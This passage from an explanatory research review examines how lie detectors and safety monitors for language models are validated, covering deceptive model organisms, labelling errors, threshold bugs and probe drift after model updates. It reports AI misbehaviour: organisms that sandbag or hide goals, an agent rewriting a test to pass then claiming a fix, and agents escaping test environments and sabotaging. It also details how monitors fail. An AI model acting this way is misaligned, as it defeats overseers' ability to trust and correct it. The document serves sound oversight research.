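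The model may also be playing a part. Many datasets rely on role-play, since most models rarely lie without encouragement. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses training prompts that begin "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person". In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, in which the agent snaps to attention. MASK would count this as dishonest, although an author who writes false dialogue is not lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real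 applications. The question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so Gemini might not have noticed this while answering them.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and they could change its answer only with extensive questioning and convincing evidence, or with prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", a simple request to stop role-playing was enough to change its answer. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen in the first case, its answer was an honest mistake, and a dataset that labels it a lie would penalise a detector for correctly raising no alarm.

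### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a character's lines in a story should count.

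Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, its answer is almost certainly deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. Every transcript labeled deceptive then contains a written plan, so a probe that only responds to written plans would score as well as one that detects deception.

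Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for instance with documents that present an invented fact as true, and then have the model lie about that belief. They still have to check that the model acquired the belief, which it often doesn't when the fact is implausible. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Agents working in realistic settings may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent rewrites a test so that it passes, then reports that it has fixed the bug, the rewriting is good evidence of what it knew. But such cases usually have several possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no model at the time deceived strategically in natural settings. That now looks less likely, because Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped from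 isolated test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object.

The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can show this without labelled examples of strategic lies.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one has the lie detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must be providing useful information. The detector could still be recognising something other than lies, such as which model has the role that benefits from lying. The win rate also doesn't measure how many honest transcripts the detector would flag.

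### Checking what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms used to test lie detectors. The labels depend on each organism believing the opposite of what it says, but the survey found limited evidence of this. For three families, the creators had not checked beliefs. One group wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). In three more families, a learned pattern of responses could explain the behaviour. The strongest evidence was for organisms that assume the user is a man, or a woman, and deny it when asked. Even so, one trained to assume the user is a woman assumed a man in 23% of new situations.

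Many of these organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is also unreliable when asked about itself. Before any such training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models that reason before answering. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing maths questions in English. To make each organism, they described the behaviour in a prompt and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited the responses, and they trained the organism on the edited versions without the prompt.

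To check the organisms' beliefs, they kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. In one, the organism's reasoning states that the user is female, but its reply claims to have no information about the user's gender. They also set new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine verb form. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks when based on the older Qwen model and 78% when based on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

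For comparison, Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The lies were false answers to trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but those that used activations or log-probabilities did much worse on the trained organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives medians, and the prompted results come from the models the organisms were based on. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

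| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using log-probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

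A detector's scores can contain information even when its balanced accuracy is near 0.5. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 when its false positive rate is 1%. The first probe still scored lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was of little use.

Training wasn't the only cause of the drop either. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender, the first and third detectors also performed at or near chance. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its drop.

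### One lie detector to validate another

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this judge had an advantage, because they had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, and these may be easier for other detectors to catch too. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its chain of thought reveals 40 of them. A monitor catches 36 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. If the test set includes only the 40 revealed lies, the monitor's measured sensitivity is 90%, while its true sensitivity is 42%. This resembles the verification bias that PRoBE guards against, except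 that here nobody can go back and examine the cases left out of the test set.

It helps to establish the belief with a method that doesn't depend on the same clues as the detector. The French translation is an example, since the organism's choice of verb ending reveals its belief about the user's gender. But this shows only that the organism holds the belief while translating. It may not hold it in another conversation where it denies knowing the user's gender.

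### Labelling knowing falsehoods instead of intent

Hollinsworth and colleagues take the first of the five workarounds and make it precise. Their target is knowing falsehoods, as defined earlier, in the model's final response. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for what the model believes:

1. The transcript clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
2. The model gives a different answer, with high probability, when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive and change as little else as possible.
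3. The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without absorbing the fact.

Oddly, the definition lets a true statement count as a knowing falsehood if the model is mistaken. Its main advantage is that in cases of the first kind, anyone can check the label by reading the transcript, and the label is the same for every model.

They used such cases, along with some that depend on well-known facts, to build FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Many are existing conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The reply "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't get the label from the final word. Language models filtered out more than half of the 455,899 candidates. Claude Fable 5 then read a sample of the remaining transcripts, and the researchers used its verdicts to estimate that 0.74%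 of the labels were wrong.

The harder test was whether probes trained on this data could detect lies that nobody can identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and made an eighth, which promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, removed the reasoning, and trained a separate probe for each.

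| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Sensitivity at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to business customers | 0.997 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
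| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

These results are strong evidence that training a probe on lies visible in the text can help it detect lies that aren't visible there. The Bird Labs organism is the clearest case because it has the goal only when its instructions say the user is a business customer. With other users, it truthfully denies having the goal, and the probe flagged just 2% of those denials.

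Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms the two studies share, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The better probe design accounts for only part of this gap, because they left the reasoning in for this comparison and the two studies used different training data, questions and honest answers.

The hidden-goal test has some of the same problems as a reference standard that we saw before. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so the selection is still circular even though the probe didn't see the reasoning. Median sensitivity was only 40%, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same honest answers they used to measure the false positive rate. The model organisms may not have been hiding much either, since asking them "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible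 replies gave a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908.

A missed lie can be hard to interpret, as with the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it hasn't been given any maths. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also adds evidence to the transcript, which makes the lie easier to detect whatever the model believes. A different tool for interpreting activations reached 0.80 without the example, so the probe may have missed a signal that was there. Researchers need a check on belief that doesn't depend on the detector, because otherwise they could explain away any missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying.

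A set of statements that a model knew were false can't provide labels for the model's intent. An investigator who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden plan needs those labels, but an operator who only wants to know whether an agent said something it knew to be wrong may not.

### Who decides what counts as misuse?

Labels for misuse often depend on facts outside the transcript, though not on what the model believes. A security tester and a criminal can ask for the same code in the same words. Reviewers therefore need a written rule for whether to judge the request, the likely user or the help the model gave. They may also need expert knowledge, for instance to decide whether laboratory instructions would work.

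High agreement between experts can be misleading when harmful cases are rare. Suppose two experts each label 10 of 1,000 transcripts harmful, and five transcripts are on both lists. The experts agree on 99% of all transcripts, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them labelled harmful.

Established datasets also contain mistakes. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model disagreed with about 30% of the official answers, and spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate. Other researchers had used these questions to collect lies, which they defined as cases where a model gave the official answer under neutral wording but a different one when the user claimed to be making a weapon. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the transcripts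 labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the official answer is wrong, the model in a transcript labelled a lie may have switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

Experts can't read every transcript, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for agents instructed to carry out hidden sabotage alongside an ordinary task. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each step, and the researchers then audited a sample weighted toward difficult steps. When asked the same question again, Haiku kept 95% to 97% of its labels. When it could also read the full transcript and the agent's reasoning, it kept 83% on a sample covering all the scenarios in one set of tests, but only 52% on steps chosen for their difficulty. Many of the changes were to steps it had first labelled undecidable.

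A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, often couldn't label the most serious cases because its provider blocked them. In one sample, the provider blocked 180 of the 316 items that Haiku had labelled as sabotage, most of them about downloading malware or leaking passwords. Leaving out blocked cases would remove much of the worst behaviour from a test set.

The labels also depend on how researchers treat unclear cases. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) returns "none" when it can't clearly tell deception from an innocent explanation, and its instructions define "none" as insufficient evidence rather than a correct or safe response. Hollinsworth and colleagues count undecidable steps as harmless. Either rule is reasonable, but some bad cases may end up in the harmless group, and a monitor that catches them will then appear to raise false alarms.

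A judge's verdict is sometimes more accurate than the label it contradicts. In a MASK example, an assistant for a church admits that the staff know about rodents but makes up reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK labels the reply honest because the label covers only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge. A judge that read the whole conversation classified the reply as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge in such cases. They also point out that replacing the labels with the judge's verdicts would make the judge 100% accurate by definition. A probe that corrected one of the judge's mistakes would then be scored as wrong.

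Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 0.7%. If they are all wrong on the same cases, the vote is still wrong on 5%. Models developed in China, for example, often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, so a panel of them might agree that a false answer is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore used an Anthropic model to label such answers. A probe trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's mistakes, and a test that uses the same judge will count those mistakes as correct.

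### What a 1% labelling error does

In the earlier example, 100 of the service's million transcripts are bad. Suppose a judge labels all 100 correctly but also labels 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones as bad. That adds 9,999 wrong labels, so only 100 of the 10,099 transcripts labelled bad are actually bad. The base rate estimated from these labels is 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%.

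The table shows how three monitors would score against these labels if the second monitor's false alarms were unrelated to the judge's errors.

| Monitor | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True predictive value | Measured predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 100 bad transcripts | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Catches 95%, with 0.1% false positives | 95% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
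| Repeats all the judge's labels | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |

The perfect monitor appears to miss 99% of bad cases, while the monitor that copies the judge appears perfect even though 99% of its alarms are false. Mistaking bad transcripts for harmless ones matters much less for the false positive rate. If the judge had labelled 10 of the bad transcripts harmless, a monitor that flagged them would appear to have a false positive rate of only 0.001%.

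The same judge would make about one mistake on a balanced test set of 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts. An error rate like the 0.74% in FIBS is therefore tolerable in a dataset where half the transcripts contain falsehoods, but far too high for finding rare cases in live traffic.

Subtracting the expected number of wrong labels doesn't solve the problem, because we would need to know the judge's error rate very precisely. An error rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would mean 100 more wrong labels, as many as there are bad transcripts. The 95% interval for the FIBS error rate runs from 0.57% to 0.99%, which is 42 times as wide as that difference.

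For fewer than a tenth of the "bad" labels to be wrong, the judge could mislabel only about one in 90,000 harmless transcripts. A more realistic approach is to have experts reread the 10,099 transcripts the judge labelled bad. As with the second check on alarms described earlier, this works well only if the experts aren't misled by the same transcripts as the judge.

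## Does the same monitor give the same answer twice?

Even if every label is right, a monitor's error rates can shift because the monitor or the model has changed. In a blood test, this would be a problem of analytical validity. A trained probe is a fixed formula, so identical activations always get the same score. But retraining the probe may produce a different formula, the model may produce different activations for the same text, and the code that sets the threshold may contain a mistake.

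### Training the probe again

Training involves some randomness, such as which examples go into the training set, controlled by a number called the seed. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies probes for encoded text in AI agents, compares three seeds. The probes weighted the activations almost identically, and the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was at most 0.006 for every model. Small differences in AUROC can still mean much larger differences in sensitivity. On Mistral-7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.968 to 0.981, which under the bell-curve model corresponds to sensitivities of 61% and 72% at a 1% false positive rate. The effect was about as large for Kramár and colleagues, whose best seed beat the median one by 0.011 on average.

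*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 deception probes that differ in four respects, and the instructions that produce the training examples matter far more than the other three. On Gemma 2 9B, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

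The choice of layer may still matter, because the Gemma comparison covered only three layers and measured ranking. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that a change as small as moving to another layer could greatly change sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate. The two findings are compatible, because a few high-scoring harmless transcripts can change that sensitivity while barely affecting the AUROC.

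Seemingly trivial changes in wording can matter too. Cooney and colleagues retrained their "did you lie?" probe with the question "Were you being honest with that response?" instead. The median balanced accuracy across models fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, but accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and on some other models it rose. The same recipe can also give different results on neighbouring versions of a model. A probe built to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B.

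How a monitor combines tokens can decide whether it is usable. Gao tried two versions of the monitor for malicious instructions planted in an agent's data, both with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms. The version that averaged activations over the whole request caught 4 of 38 bad cases and raised no false alarms. The version that read only the last token caught 20, but flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). There would have been about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms if the harmless cases used to set the threshold had resembled those in the test, so the threshold probably failed because the two sets differed.

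### An error in a published threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple factual statements. They inserted each statement as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether it was true. They then fit a logistic regression to predict from one layer's activations which instruction the model had received. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens. They meant to set the threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary chat requests would score above it.

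They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, along with the sensitivities of 95% to 99% mentioned earlier. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the reported sensitivity only by setting the threshold as the released code does, which appears to differ from the method in the paper. The paper describes averaging the scores within each reply and setting the threshold at the value that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pools the token scores from all the ordinary replies and uses the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold set as the paper describes, sensitivity on a role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for that test set, so the other reported sensitivities may have changed by more or less.

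Sensitivity fell after the correction, so the original threshold must have been too low, and the monitor flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This is surprising because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would make the pooled threshold too high. Short replies could explain the result. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, the other 20 have five tokens each, and every token in the short replies scores higher than any token in the long ones. The short replies supply only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the pooled threshold falls within the range of scores from the long replies. The monitor then flags all 20 short replies, a false positive rate of at least 2%.

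Rerunning the released code would have produced 96% every time. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* lets anyone reproduce all its numbers exactly, except the scores from a language model judge. It fixes the seed at every random step and uses digital fingerprints to confirm that the data files have not changed. This is good practice, but an exact rerun also reproduces any mistake in the code. Cooney and colleagues found the discrepancy because they built the probe from the written description, and they could trace its cause because the original code was public.

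A much simpler check would probably have caught it too. Once the threshold is set, someone can run the finished monitor on 1,000 ordinary replies and count how many it flags. If it flags well over ten, something is wrong.

Differences can also come from how a monitor is described in writing. Cooney and colleagues trained their version on the last five tokens of each shortened statement, whereas *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the same recipe as using all the tokens except the last five. Gao disclosed a smaller ambiguity in his own work. His early records define an alarm as a score at or above the threshold, while the final version requires a score strictly above it. No decision changed, because no test score equalled the threshold. But if a monitor rounded its scores to two decimal places, many harmless transcripts could score exactly at the threshold, and the choice of definition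 would then affect the false positive rate.

### Replacing the model under a fixed probe

Operators often change a model while keeping its monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how this affects linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. For each monitor, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using slightly different samples, and then left the probes unchanged while updating the model in up to twelve ways.

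Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less computing power and memory to run. The rest were fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Duan used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA does the same training on a quantized model.

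Duan completed 2,520 "cells", each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The table shows how often the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
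| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The large gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. At cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization stayed below 7% and every type of fine-tuning stayed above 35%. Separate and merged LoRA weights affected almost exactly the same cells, so the damage seems to come from the training, regardless of how the operator installs the weights.

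The monitors also differed greatly from one another. These medians cover all the updates, including quantization:

| Monitor | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in sensitivity at 1% false positives | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
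| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The high-stakes monitor lost the most sensitivity although its AUROC hardly changed. The personal-information monitor probably lost less because its sensitivity was already low. On the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.848 means a sensitivity of only 19% at this false positive rate. Some of this monitor's large fall in AUROC may come from the choice of updates, since one of the LoRA adapters specifically trained the model to remove personal information. But changing a behaviour doesn't always damage the monitor for it. The monitor for requests the model should refuse stayed fairly stable even when Duan fine-tuned the model on refusals.

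These results need some caution because the cells come from only eight pairings of model and monitor, so they amount to far fewer than 2,520 independent tests. Each dataset had at most 1,000 examples, about half of them harmless, and Duan kept 30% for testing. That leaves around 150 harmless test cases per monitor, so one or two examples determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and the high-stakes examples came from templates.

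Other researchers have found losses of different sizes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes lost an average of 0.051 to 0.097 AUROC after LoRA training on refusals. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a median loss of about 0.009 in nine LoRA runs on one Mistral model, and could not explain why the loss was so much smaller.

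### Repairing the probe without new labels

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was therefore still in the activations, but the old probe's weights no longer matched it. This suggests a repair that needs no new labels. An operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new activations into their old equivalents, and applies the original probe to the converted activations.

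Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it succeeded on all 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but recovery was often close to complete. The personal-information monitor, for example, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts from the two models, the map made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the matching.

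Bakker and Louizos propose avoiding the problem by changing the probe's input. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference texts. These angles tend to change less than the activations themselves, and probes trained on them degraded less after updates than ordinary probes did.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

All these losses and repairs concern AUROC. Shire and Kim measured how false alarms change when an operator replaces the model but keeps the probe and the threshold. In 18 comparisons on models of up to 9 billion parameters, they set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and then replaced each model with a publicly released successor. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for needing repair.

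The false positive rate nevertheless at least doubled in ten of the comparisons. In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Sensitivity also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful and harmless prompts both scored higher. With 100 bad transcripts in a million, as in the earlier example, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 0.4% to 0.05%.

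A shift like this can increase false positives while leaving the ranking of scores, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. In most of their later comparisons, Shire and Kim could account for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 using only the average and spread of the harmless scores.

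A shift in the other direction is harder to notice, because the operator only sees fewer alarms. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value, but sensitivity also fell, from 74% to 37%.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-trained version. Updates between instruction-trained models produced fewer increases, but Shire and Kim also used a different prompt format for that second group, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

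The remedy is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. With 1,000 such prompts, this returned the false positive rate to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons from the first group. In the worst case, sensitivity was then 35%, slightly below the original 40%. Duan's repair restored the false positive rate less reliably. The rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 tests with another. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to check the threshold.

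### Which changes call for a new validation?

Duan recommends revalidating after any fine-tuning but only spot-checking after quantization. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false positive rate again after every update. Their stricter advice seems right, because Duan's reassuring quantization results are about how well the monitor ranks cases, and neither study measured false alarms at an unchanged threshold after quantization. The check also takes little effort. Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%.

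A monitor needs rechecking even after a short training run. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on safety data for just 25 steps, and the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to at most 1.6 times the target. New hardware seems less risky. When they ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

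| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New hardware, same model | Score stored transcripts again and compare the alarms |
| Quantization | Count false alarms on stored harmless transcripts and spot-check known bad ones |
| Fine-tuning, new model version, or new standing instructions or prompt format | Set the threshold again, then measure both error rates on separate transcripts |
| New threshold code | Count alarms on whole harmless transcripts |
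| New training data, seed, layer or way of combining tokens | Validate it as a new monitor |

An operator can't detect a loss of sensitivity from harmless transcripts alone, so they also need a stored set of confirmed bad ones. The harmless set should include difficult cases as well as ordinary traffic. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false positive rate on Shire and Kim's main test set rose by 17%, but the monitor flagged safe prompts that merely sound dangerous 2.2 times as often.

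At a false positive rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless transcripts produce about ten false alarms, which is usually enough to notice if the rate doubles. A stricter threshold requires proportionately more transcripts.

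## Does the monitor still work on data unlike its training data?

Even when the model stays the same, a monitor's input can change as users bring new topics, longer files and new ways of asking. A probe that did well on familiar datasets may do much worse on these inputs. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this drop for probes that detect attacks on language models, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts.

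Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four-fifths of them and tests on the rest, so each dataset appears in both the training and test data. Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Under the bell-curve model, this means sensitivity fell from 92% to 34% at a 1% false positive rate. Across four models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

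Some of this drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and ranking all their scores together lowers measured performance if the probes use different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 percentage points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found larger drops for probes that detect harmful requests, which were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

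A drop like this has two possible explanations, and the low score on new data doesn't show which is right. The probe may have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the behaviour, in which case the original result was misleading. Or it may have learned a real signal that changes with the setting, in which case the original result was correct, but only for the setting tested.

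### When the dataset gives away the label

Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's collection, counting two similar ones as one, 11 contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. This gave probes a shortcut, because they could label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising the source, for instance by treating anything formatted like a company email as harmless. A classifier trained to identify each prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time.

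It is less clear that the probes relied on this. Five datasets have a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts, so recognising the source doesn't reveal the label, yet the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data was still 12.5 points. Fomin also tried several standard corrections, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier study found that dataset-specific features did not causally account for the drop. *False Sense of Security* attributes the problem to superficial patterns, but on Fomin's evidence, shortcuts probably explain only part of it.

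### Numbers, copies and length

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested probes on four families of open models in five scenarios and reported several shortcuts in their own data. In one scenario, they placed each request inside text that made it look like either a test or ordinary use. The test versions had item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could do better than chance without representing anything about safety.

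The researchers reworded the requests to check whether the probe relied on shortcuts. The AUROC fell by only 0.007, well within the limit they had set. But the rewording left the item numbers in place, so the check could not detect that the probe relied on them.

The same data also contained repeated requests, with only 700 distinct requests in 1,000 rows. The researchers had split the data by row, using 600 for training and 400 for testing. If each of the 300 extra rows was a second copy of a different request, about 36% of the test rows would have had a copy in the training set, and a probe could get those right by memorising them. Earlier, a loading error had returned placeholder text instead of real examples, and a probe could reach a perfect AUROC by recognising the placeholders.

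In another scenario, which varied the persona the model adopted, the label recorded whether a follow-up request succeeded. The researchers compared their probe with a logistic regression that knew only the length of the model's response:

| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of response length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
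| Gemma-3-12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

On three of the four models, counting words would have worked better than using the probe. Even a high AUROC on this test would not have been evidence that the probe detected anything beyond length. The comparison doesn't show that the probe used length, and on Llama it evidently made poor use of it, or its score would have been much higher. Length may still be a meaningful cue, since refusals are often short.

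Li and colleagues then ran a new experiment on the first scenario. They gave every item the same number and kept all copies of a request on the same side of each split. They trained new probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model's answer would be unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models labeled it unsafe. The probes' AUROC was 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen3.

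The Llama result is impressive because the probe makes its prediction before the model has written a word. But only 49 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, and the labels include any mistakes the judges share. The AUROC also fell from 0.983 to 0.808 when the researchers gave Llama the requests as plain text instead of in its usual chat format. The responses and their labels changed with the format too, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how well one probe transfers, but it does show that 0.983 isn't a general property of the method.

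### Detecting a harmful request is not predicting a harmful answer

A probe can also fail in a new setting because it was trained on a different target. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. A probe for harmful requests correctly gives this exchange a high score of 0.998, while the probe for unsafe answers correctly gives it a low score of 0.069.

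The two targets are easy to confuse in a test because unsafe answers mostly follow harmful requests. Half of the 1,000 requests in the new experiment were harmful. Suppose all 49 of Llama's unsafe answers came from that half. A perfect detector of harmful requests, which gives every harmful request one score and every harmless request a lower one, would then rank the 49 unsafe cases above 500 of the 951 safe ones and level with the other 451. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for unsafe answers would be

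(500 + 451/2) / 951 = 0.763.

So a probe could reach 0.76 without containing any information about what the model will do. As an alarm for unsafe answers, it would flag 500 requests to find 49, and about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

The remedy is to test the probe only on harmful requests, where recognising harm in the request no longer helps. On these requests, the probe for unsafe answers had an AUROC of 0.973 on Llama and between 0.810 and 0.898 on the other three models, which is good evidence that it predicts whether the answer will be unsafe.

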